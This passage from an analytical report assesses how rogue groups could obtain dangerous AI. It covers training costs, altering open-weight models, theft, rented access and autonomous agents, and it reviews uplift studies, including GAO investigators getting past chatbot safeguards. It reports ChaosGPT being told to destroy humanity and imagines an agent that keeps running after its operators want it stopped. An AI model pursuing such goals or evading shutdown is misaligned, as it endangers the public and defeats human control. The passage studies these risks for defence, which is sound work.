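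Prosecutors had not charged LaSota, the alleged cult leader, with any of the killings, according to Courthouse News (2025). Maryland prosecutors charged her, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, with drug, gun and trespassing offences after their arrest in February 2025. LaSota also faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive, which she argues violates her right to bear arms. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that she was preparing to represent herself in that case in November 2026.

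The arrests show how a label like "cult" can help police, and how it can also be applied to someone because of the people he was arrested with. A landowner found the three living in trucks on his property and called the police. The state trooper who came had learned of an article about the Zizians, published the day before, so he was determined to identify the strangers before letting them leave. The label helped him find people whom several states wanted to question. Blank was labelled too, and his lawyer argued that a judge should not keep him in jail "because of the company in which he was arrested".

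Nothing in these allegations resembles any of Torres's four aims. The dead are a landlord, a member's parents, a border agent and two members of the group, and the alleged weapons are guns and blades. The case is evidence that people with technical skill and intense beliefs about AI can become violent, but not that they want mass destruction or would use AI to achieve it. The wider community that some members came from mostly wants powerful AI to be built more carefully or not at all.

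### Worshippers and successors

Other people would welcome an AI more powerful than humanity, and some have built a religion around the idea. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, founded the best-known example, Way of the Future, in California in 2015. He expected machines to become much more intelligent than people and wanted power to pass to them smoothly, with humans treating the new intelligence as something like a god. The church held few if any regular services. Levandowski closed it around the end of 2020 and gave its remaining money to a civil-rights charity, then announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

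A belief of this kind could in principle become dangerous if followers decided they had a duty to bring their god into existence whatever the risk. Such a duty would resemble the apocalyptic belief that people must bring about the end themselves. Way of the Future, however, hoped for a peaceful transition and had no means of building such a machine, although Levandowski's profession gave him more relevant expertise than Asahara had.

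A few scientists hold a related, non-religious view. The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1980s that intelligent machines will be humanity's children and that people should be content to let them inherit the future. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, has said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it. They argue that what matters is that intelligence continues, whatever body it has. Critics reply that the people who would be replaced have not agreed to this, and that a machine might have no experiences or values worth continuing.

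These thinkers do not advocate violence, and they generally imagine a gradual handover or an inheritance. Classing them with omnicidal groups would be a mistake, like treating the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as terrorists. Their view could still matter more than any cult's, because some of the people who find it attractive work in AI research. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. A company director with that opinion could act on it without a conspiracy. Torres's 2023 chapter allows for this concern by combining its typology with the researcher Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which focuses on the powerful institutions most responsible for creating catastrophic risks.

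### Whether anyone has tried to build a dangerous AI

Kallenborn and Ackerman treat a superintelligence in terrorist hands as a future possibility and name no group that has tried to build one. The charges against the Zizians do not concern any AI system, and neither Way of the Future nor the advocates of AI successors set out to make a harmful AI. The closest thing to an attempt came in 2023, when one anonymous person used a commercial model to run ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity.

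This finding is less reassuring than the equivalent one about biological weapons, because groups have had decades to attempt a biological weapon, and several did. Kallenborn and Ackerman were writing in 2023, and until recently there was no AI worth stealing or modifying for such a purpose. A group that altered a downloaded model on its own computers would also leave fewer traces than Aum, which had factories that smelled and neighbours who complained. Aum's leaders looked into nearly every weapon they had heard of, including some that existed only in science fiction. A group with their curiosity and money would be unlikely to ignore AI today.

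## How a small group could obtain a dangerous AI system

A group with Aum's money and curiosity would have five ways to obtain a dangerous AI system today. It could train a model, download and alter one, steal one, rent access to one, or give one a harmful goal and let it act on its own. The costs range from hundreds of millions of dollars to the price of a monthly subscription.

| Route | Rough cost in 2026 | Skill needed | Who might notice |
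|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | A team of specialists | Chip sellers, cloud companies, job applicants |
| Altering an open-weight model | From about $2,500 for hardware to several million dollars | Moderate to expert | Hardly anyone |
| Stealing a model | Unknown | Expert intruders or a trusted employee | The company's security staff |
| Renting access | From $20 a month | Almost none | The company that runs the model |
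| Setting an agent loose | The cost of running the model | Little | The company that runs the model, if any, and the targets |

### Training a model

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert that number into money:

**cost = operations ÷ operations a chip completes per hour × price of a chip per hour**

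The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Denain and Wu assume that a chip can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of that speed, and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% of the theoretical speed and $2 an hour, the training would take 6.5 million chip-hours and cost $13 million. Across the full range of assumptions, the cost runs from $7 million to $33 million.

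About 3,000 chips could do this in three months, using as much electricity as several thousand homes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the price of a comparable chip at roughly $40,000. Buying 3,000 would cost about $120 million, so a rogue group would almost certainly rent them.

The final training run is also only part of the cost, because developers first spend heavily on experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. At those rates, a group whose final run cost $13 million would spend between $57 million and $135 million on research computing in total. Staff would add to that, and an older Epoch AI analysis put them at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. A group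 that copies proven methods could skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, so the saving is uncertain.

Training a frontier model is far beyond a small group's means. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive training run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of running models for customers. Even a very rich group could at most train an imitation of a recent open-weight model, which it could instead download for free. Training a narrow scientific model that nobody has published makes more sense and can be cheap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of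 AI Capabilities*, note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did.

Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could check their customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. But an identity check doesn't reveal what a customer's model is for. Aum, for example, operated through registered companies, and most of its members had no criminal record.

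Laws on AI training mostly apply above a threshold of computing operations. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that the EU's AI Act generally covers models trained with more than 10²³ operations that can generate text, sound, images or video. Above 10²⁵, a model may count as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Its developer must notify the EU's AI Office without delay, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. California's SB 53 has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks.

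A rogue group would not notify anyone. The thresholds also miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took about half of 10²⁵ operations to train, though the EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other criteria. As methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold exempts better models every year. More models also cross it. The first known model above 10²⁶ operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. The thresholds are useful mainly because they make large companies disclose risks in the models that a rogue group would most want to copy.

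### Downloading a model and altering it

The further open-weight models lag behind closed ones, the less a group gains by downloading one and removing its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, measured on an index that combines many tests.

Other measures give a longer lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the shorter lags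 probably understate how far behind open models are.

Frontier performance also reaches home computers quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The original analysis, copied on Longterm Wiki, found a lag of 6 to 12 months using a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The real lag may be somewhat longer, according to the analysis, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. A group with such a card can run a model without a cloud company, so nobody else sees its requests.

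Larger open models need better hardware but are still cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models from Anthropic.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous an attacker could make it in the worst case. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cyber-attacks.

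The altered model refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities, but overall it performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The altered model answered written biology questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It added little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might slightly increase the biological ability available to everyone, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

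In the same study, training on about half as much biological data had no visible effect on the model's biology scores. Filtering probably has to remove much more than that to protect an open model.

The gpt-oss study is good evidence about one model in 2025, but its reasoning is risky as a general rule. If companies may release any model that is only slightly more capable than existing open models, many small increases can add up to a large one. Fifteen releases, each 5% more capable than the last, would double the capability of the models attackers can download. The comparison with o3 is also out of date. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability since it began testing in 2023.

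This route has the weakest control of the five. The main control is the developer's decision whether to release the weights. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for that decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk did not yet cover open models.

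### Stealing a model or joining a laboratory

Zhang summarises a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that ranks potential thieves of model weights on five levels. The second level covers a single professional with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The third covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top two cover institutions with leading cyber capabilities, such as intelligence agencies.

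Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, argues that the groups AI would help most to make weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft even at the third level. This is plausible for small cells, since a group able to steal from a leading laboratory would already have rare skills. It is less convincing for large organisations, and Pilz and colleagues include "major terrorist groups" among those that might attempt such a theft.

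A cult's devoted members may take ordinary jobs and wait for years, which gives it an advantage over a criminal syndicate. In 2000 Japanese police reported that companies linked to Aum had written software for the Defence Agency, other government bodies and dozens of private firms. The customers had not known who the programmers were.

Laboratories can limit how many employees have access to the weights, keep records that nobody can alter, and run programmes to detect disloyal staff. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend such measures against secret tampering as well as theft. They name insiders and terrorist organisations among those who might try to change a model so that it serves them while others use it. They consider the defences against this still badly underdeveloped. Background checks before hiring also cannot detect extreme beliefs that an employee adopts later.

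Theft is less attractive because open models soon catch up with closed ones, so a group that steals a model takes a great risk to get something it could probably download within a year. Theft is most valuable when a company withholds a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos over its cyber abilities. The damage is greatest if the thief publishes the weights, because every other group can then get them too.

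### Renting access

According to Zhang, consumer subscriptions to a leading model cost $20 or $100 a month in April 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years.

Renting access to an AI system takes the least skill, but it gives the group almost no secrecy, because the company can read its requests, ban it and inform the police. These controls work best against careless users, since requests that look innocent reveal little. A group banned by one company can also try another, or use an open model hosted by a less careful company.

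Banning a group from a monitored service can also make it harder to investigate, because the group may switch to a model on its own computers and stop leaving the company records that could expose its plan. Companies therefore have a reason to report the most alarming cases to the police as well as close the account.

### Setting an agent loose

In 2023, an anonymous operator told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. The operator needed only paid access to an OpenAI model and Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a model set itself tasks and carry them out in turn. The operator publicized the attempt from the start by posting videos of it, and Twitter soon suspended the agent's account.

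A similar experiment today would start with a much better model. AISI's simulated company network requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 stalled before the end but got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. At $46 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $46,000, which even a fairly small group could afford.

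If the agent runs on a company's service, the company can end the experiment by closing the account. If it runs on the group's own computers, only the banks, websites and other businesses it has to deal with can still restrict it, and they may not be able to tell it from a human customer.

### Falling costs and a moving frontier

Almost every route gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's 2025 review estimates that better training methods and data make models three times cheaper to develop each year. If that rate continued, a result that takes a $100 million training run today would cost $1 million in about 4.2 years.

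How soon a small group could obtain a dangerous AI system depends heavily on how fast the computing needed for a given ability falls, which nobody knows well. An Epoch AI newsletter's best guess is that it falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Another Epoch AI analysis found about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the fall may be faster still.

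| Yearly fall in cost | Years for a $100 million run to reach $1 million |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 1.2 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times further. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023.

Pilz and colleagues explain why greater efficiency does not let small groups catch up. It lets more people afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but it also gives everyone, including the richest companies, more performance for the same money (the performance effect). New abilities therefore tend to reach the largest companies first, then smaller firms, and only later individuals.

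The largest companies are also spending more. According to *Trends in AI*, frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million run would rise to about $19 billion in 4.2 years. By the time the rogue group spent its $1 million, the leading company would be spending 19,000 times as much and using methods at least as good. Such growth cannot last indefinitely, but even much slower growth would leave the group far behind.

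The lag of open models gives defenders with access to better models the head start that Bernardi and colleagues want, and AISI describes it as time to repair software. But the repairs must reach users before attackers exploit the flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

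Having a better model does not help defenders much where attack is inherently easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues worry especially about biotechnology, since even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design. A better model also helps less when there is a limit to how well a task can be done. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing. Similarly, if a future model is good enough for a catastrophic attack, it will remain good enough even after better models appear. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict the spread of abilities that strongly favour attackers before small groups can reproduce them.

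### A group with Aum's resources

The route a group would take depends on its strengths. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many describe attackers only vaguely, with words such as "terrorists" or "low skilled". As a result, two companies can appear to test for the same danger while assuming very different attackers. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing a model, each with four or five tiers.

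Zhang puts the cost of Aum's sarin programme at about $69 million in 2026 dollars, which is in the top financial tier. The other ratings in this table come from applying Zhang's definitions to the cult's history.

| Attribute | What it measures | Aum's likely tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI models | Unknown | It would depend on recruits |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the kind of attack planned | 4 of 5 in chemistry, 3 of 5 in biology | It made sarin but lacked practical skill with bacteria |
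| Organisational capacity | Division of labour and leadership | 4 of 5 | It had a central command but learned poorly from failure |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and buildings already available | 3 of 4 | It had its own laboratories and a chemical plant |
| Financial capacity | Money to buy what is missing | 5 of 5 | It spent well over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Length of preparation | 5 of 5 | It persisted for years |

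With $69 million, such a group could pay for five final training runs like Kimi K2.5's, but less than half the research computing MiniMax bought in a year. It would do better to download a model and spend a few million dollars adapting it, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. That would require a handful of skilled engineers, so recruitment would limit the group more than money would.

The profile also shows which safety tests are relevant. Testing whether AI helps complete novices is of little use for judging how much it would have helped Aum's chemists, who already knew chemistry. Aum's biologists might have gained more, since they had nobody to tell them why their work kept failing. Zhang similarly imagines a graduate student in microbiology who would use AI more for planning than for facts.

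Few groups resemble Aum. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost under $50,000. Their organisers could have afforded to rent a model or buy a gaming graphics card, but not to train a large model. Plots also tend to be short, and in 272 American cases with usable dates, about half of the attackers prepared for 95 days or less. Most terrorists would therefore use whatever AI is available when they start planning, and only an unusually patient group would wait years for costs to fall.

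### A group that cannot control its own system

A rogue group is poorly equipped to control a powerful AI system because it has few specialists and cannot ask the developer for help. Özcan and colleagues note that retraining can cause faults that standard tests often miss. The group may also be unable to tell whether somebody tampered with the model before it was downloaded. Banerjee and Aarne expect even governments to struggle to detect such tampering. Removing a model's refusals makes it accept more orders, but does not ensure that it will carry out a long task as the group intended.

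With current systems, the plan will most likely fail, though it can still hurt people. An unreliable agent may waste the group's money, attack the wrong target or attract attention.

An AI agent that kept going after the group wanted to stop would be harder to deal with than a human conspiracy. Police could arrest the leaders without ending the attack, and a leader who surrendered could not call it off. Threats and negotiation might not work either. The authorities would have to find every running copy and persuade the owners of the computers, possibly in many countries, to shut it down.

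The harm an uncontrollable model did would depend on how capable it was compared with everything else in the world. Pilz and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the leading companies would probably encounter such a model first, and so could warn others. Defenders would also have far more computers. Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. But the companies' early discovery would be of little use if they kept it to themselves, or if nobody had found a way to control such models. Without a way to control them, even a well-meaning group could not control a model it released, so its intentions would hardly matter.

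A fringe technology group that released such a system by mistake would have no reason to want the damage to continue. Its members could help the authorities find and stop the system, unless fear of prosecution kept them from coming forward.

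## How much AI helps attackers in tests and trials

Measuring uplift, the extra help AI gives attackers, requires a comparison with what they could do using only books, search engines and their own knowledge. Many published tests measure only what AI models can do, or what people can do with them, so they cannot show how much the AI added.

Researchers mostly use three designs.

| Design | What researchers record | What the design leaves out |
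|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | How often a model gives help that it should refuse | Whether the help changes what a person can do |
| Expert questions | How much a model knows, often compared with specialists | Whether a novice could turn the answers into results |
| Randomised trial | How much better people do with AI than without it | Secrecy, a real motive and usually months of work |

Zhang adds expert red-teaming, a longer version of the harmful-request test. Specialists play the attacker and judge how much the model helped, so the results depend on who the specialists are and what resources they have.

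### Asking a model for help with an attack

In April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested it once. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, all four produced feasible plans in under 12 hours.

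The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators overcame them each time with techniques that were already common. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a bomb squad.

GAO accepts that the information was not new, but is concerned that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". The weeks or months look like an estimate rather than a measurement, because GAO's summary mentions no comparison team that planned the same attacks without AI. All four attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 40% to 100%. GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, and all four companies told it that they had since improved their safeguards.

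The test shows that determined professionals could get a plan out of leading commercial models in the spring of 2026, but not that a terrorist cell could carry it out, since nobody had to buy materials, build anything or stay hidden. A suspended account delayed the investigators only a little, but it could lead the police to a real attacker. Even 12 hours of refusals would have been only mildly reassuring, because a real group could keep trying for months or switch to another model.

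The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested how chatbots respond to less determined users. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios between November and December 2025. The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases.

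CCDH analysed 720 responses, four from each chatbot in each scenario. Insurance Business' *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of the scenarios. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

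Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. CCDH's criterion for assistance is also loose as a measure of uplift, because it includes maps of a school campus, which a pupil could easily find without a chatbot. But the study does measure whether chatbots respond sensibly to a teenager who talks about killing people. For a lonely teenager, being discouraged may matter more than being refused a map.

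Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, used a much stricter criterion in a test it published in October 2026. *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (Fichten, 2026) reports that the non-profit put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models and that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject" or scored below 90 out of 100 overall.

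A single bad answer is reasonable cause for alarm, since an attacker may need only one. But if one bad answer fails a model, its chance of failing depends on how many questions the testers ask. Suppose a model gives a complete answer to one in 200 of these questions on average. It would fail a 200-question test about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰), and so receive the same verdict as a model that answers everything.

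The failure rate also depends on which models are in the sample. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that every model with its safeguards removed failed. One small Meta model scored 97 as released and about 3 without its safeguards. Adding more such models would therefore raise the failure rate even if no developer's own product had become less safe.

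Claude did well in CCDH's study and was among the safest models in a pilot whose results Tech Against Terrorism published in July. But Claude and the other three platforms GAO tested all gave its investigators a feasible plan. These results are consistent because the pilot allowed only one question and answer, while GAO's investigators persisted for hours. A model's response to a single request is a poor predictor of what a patient expert can get from it.

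### Comparing the answers with a web search

The pilot went further than the other two studies in trying to measure uplift. Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what is easy to find on the web. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so a check of only the opening words would have counted these as refusals.

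*Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the pilot in a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how the testers compared the models' answers with public material. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. The testers then graded the difference between that material and the model's answer. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public material. Nine gave accurate operational detail.

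This comparison is better than none, but it is between two texts, so it does not show whether a person given the better text would achieve more, or whether someone with a library and several weeks would have made up the difference. The pilot may also understate the danger, because it allowed no second attempt, used only English and covered 26 of roughly 150 kinds of misuse. The rate of help ranged from 17% to 42% depending on how requests were worded, even when their technical content was identical.

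*Guardrails Under Test* argues against looking for one decisive disclosure that turns a harmless person into a bomber. For someone who is radicalising alone, many small contributions may add up, such as a corrected mistake, a removed doubt or the sense that somebody takes the project seriously. If so, grading answers one at a time would miss most of the effect. This is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it by following anyone through a long exchange.

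These studies also do not measure demand for AI among terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism's October report found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it had tested, except for one extremist chatbot. *Guardrails Under Test* largely agrees with sceptics that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and adaptable tools, but argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer has all of these qualities.

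### Scoring models on expert questions

Tests that measure a model's expert knowledge avoid the problem of refusals. Zhang describes two that are common in biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading scientific literature and interpreting figures. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about practical problems in a virology laboratory.

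The virology test was meant to measure knowledge that is hard to find in print. In results published in April 2025, expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Zhang reports that on another test of practical laboratory knowledge, which OpenAI ran that year, the best models came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts.

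Such tests are easy to repeat, so they are useful for tracking how models change. But a test question describes the problem clearly and usually includes the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts are relevant, and may not recognise a wrong answer. If a model is right 44% of the time, someone still has to find out which answers are right, and that can take weeks in a laboratory.

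The score also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. A hundred tries are realistic if software can check each answer immediately, as when a program either runs or crashes, but not if every check uses up scarce material. This is one reason Zhang proposes that testers specify the attacker in advance.

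A low score is weak evidence of safety, because the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Its red-teaming had suggested that the model could speed up research but not produce truly new insights.

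High scores can also mislead. They show that the knowledge is available to someone who can use it, which is alarming if the user is a trained scientist but less so if they have never worked in a laboratory.

### Biology trials with people

Randomised trials directly measure how much AI helps. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare their results.

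*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by RAND in January 2024, describes an early exercise of this kind. Small teams spent seven weeks planning an attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Experts found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. The exercise used 2023 models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

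Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those given AI used models without the usual safeguards. Later trials tested novices. Scale AI, an AI company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked with researchers from Oxford and Berkeley to test them on written and computer-based tasks. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had novices carry out harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus.

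| Trial | Without AI | With AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: average score for a written plan | 25% | 63% | ± 13 points for each group |
| Scale AI and partners: novices' accuracy on biosecurity tasks | Baseline | About 4.2 times the baseline | 95% interval from 2.6 to 6.9 times |
| Active Site: novices who completed the core laboratory work | 6.6% | 5.2% | No significant difference |

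Anthropic's result amounts to a 2.5-fold improvement. The margins of error are wide, and their extreme ends would give a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models.

This is one of the measurements behind Amodei's statement that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some areas. But a plan's score doesn't measure its chance of success. A plan that earns 63% of the marks may still contain an error that makes it useless, and one that earns 25% would almost certainly fail, so the ratio between their chances of working could be far from 2.5. The participants also only had to write plans, so the trial did not test how a group would cope when a supplier asked questions or a culture died.

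The Scale AI trial covered eight sets of tasks and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Zhang summarises the main result as novices with AI being roughly four times as accurate as similar novices with only ordinary internet search. The full paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also reports that novices with AI did better than experts with internet access but no AI on three of the four sets of tasks where the two groups were compared.

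That is a large effect, and the interval is far enough from 1 that chance is unlikely to explain it. But the tasks involved no hands-on work, and a ratio doesn't show how accurate people were to begin with. A rise from 5% to 20% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold improvements, but only after the second are the answers usually right.

Active Site's *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the closest test yet of the sceptics' claim about tacit knowledge. About half of the 153 participants had the internet alone, and the rest had the internet and AI. The researchers had registered completion of the work as their main measure in advance, and only four people with AI and five without it finished.

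The novices with AI did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

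Narayanan, Kapoor and other sceptics can fairly cite this trial. It tested what they said mattered, and the models of mid-2025 did not make untrained people competent virologists in one summer. But with only four people finishing in one group and five in the other, the trial cannot exclude a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect it.

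### Why writing and laboratory work gave different results

The trials must disagree partly because their tasks differ. AI produces text, so it helps most when the answer is text. Participants working in a laboratory also need manual skill and the experience to notice when something looks wrong. Danzig gave a similar explanation for Aum's failures with bacteria.

The novices may also have used the AI badly. In the Scale AI trial, models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were assisting, so the novices were missing some of the available help by asking the wrong questions or ignoring good answers. Practice could reduce that loss, as could a model that guided the user through each stage, which Amodei imagines. If that happened, the laboratory trial would describe an early period, before people had learned to use the tool.

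All these results are also limited by their age. The laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old. A large trial takes months to plan, run and publish, while developers release new models several times a year, so its results will nearly always describe systems that better ones have replaced. The results can still serve as a baseline if somebody repeats the trial with current models.

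It is also unclear whether a real group would do better or worse than the volunteers, who had a lawful laboratory, ready supplies and no need to hide. A secret group would lack these advantages, but it could recruit trained people, divide the work and keep trying for years. Active Site's participants were novices, so its trial is weak evidence of how much AI would have helped Aum's trained scientists. A trial with junior scientists who have learned some techniques but keep failing at others would be more relevant to a group like Aum.

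Zhang cites recent work at RAND which found that slight differences in participants' expertise, equipment and circumstances can change a trial's results in large and unexpected ways. Without being dishonest, a company could find a small effect from AI by recruiting people who already know the subject, or a large one by recruiting people who know nothing about it.

### Cyber-attacks without a human helper

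In cyber-security, researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without human help. If a novice could not break into the network without AI, nearly everything the model achieves counts as uplift for that novice, who only has to start the program.

The UK's AISI runs the best-known tests of this kind. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Moonshot published the model's weights later that month. An attack that stops at step 17 has failed, but it could save a lot of work for a skilled human who took over from there.

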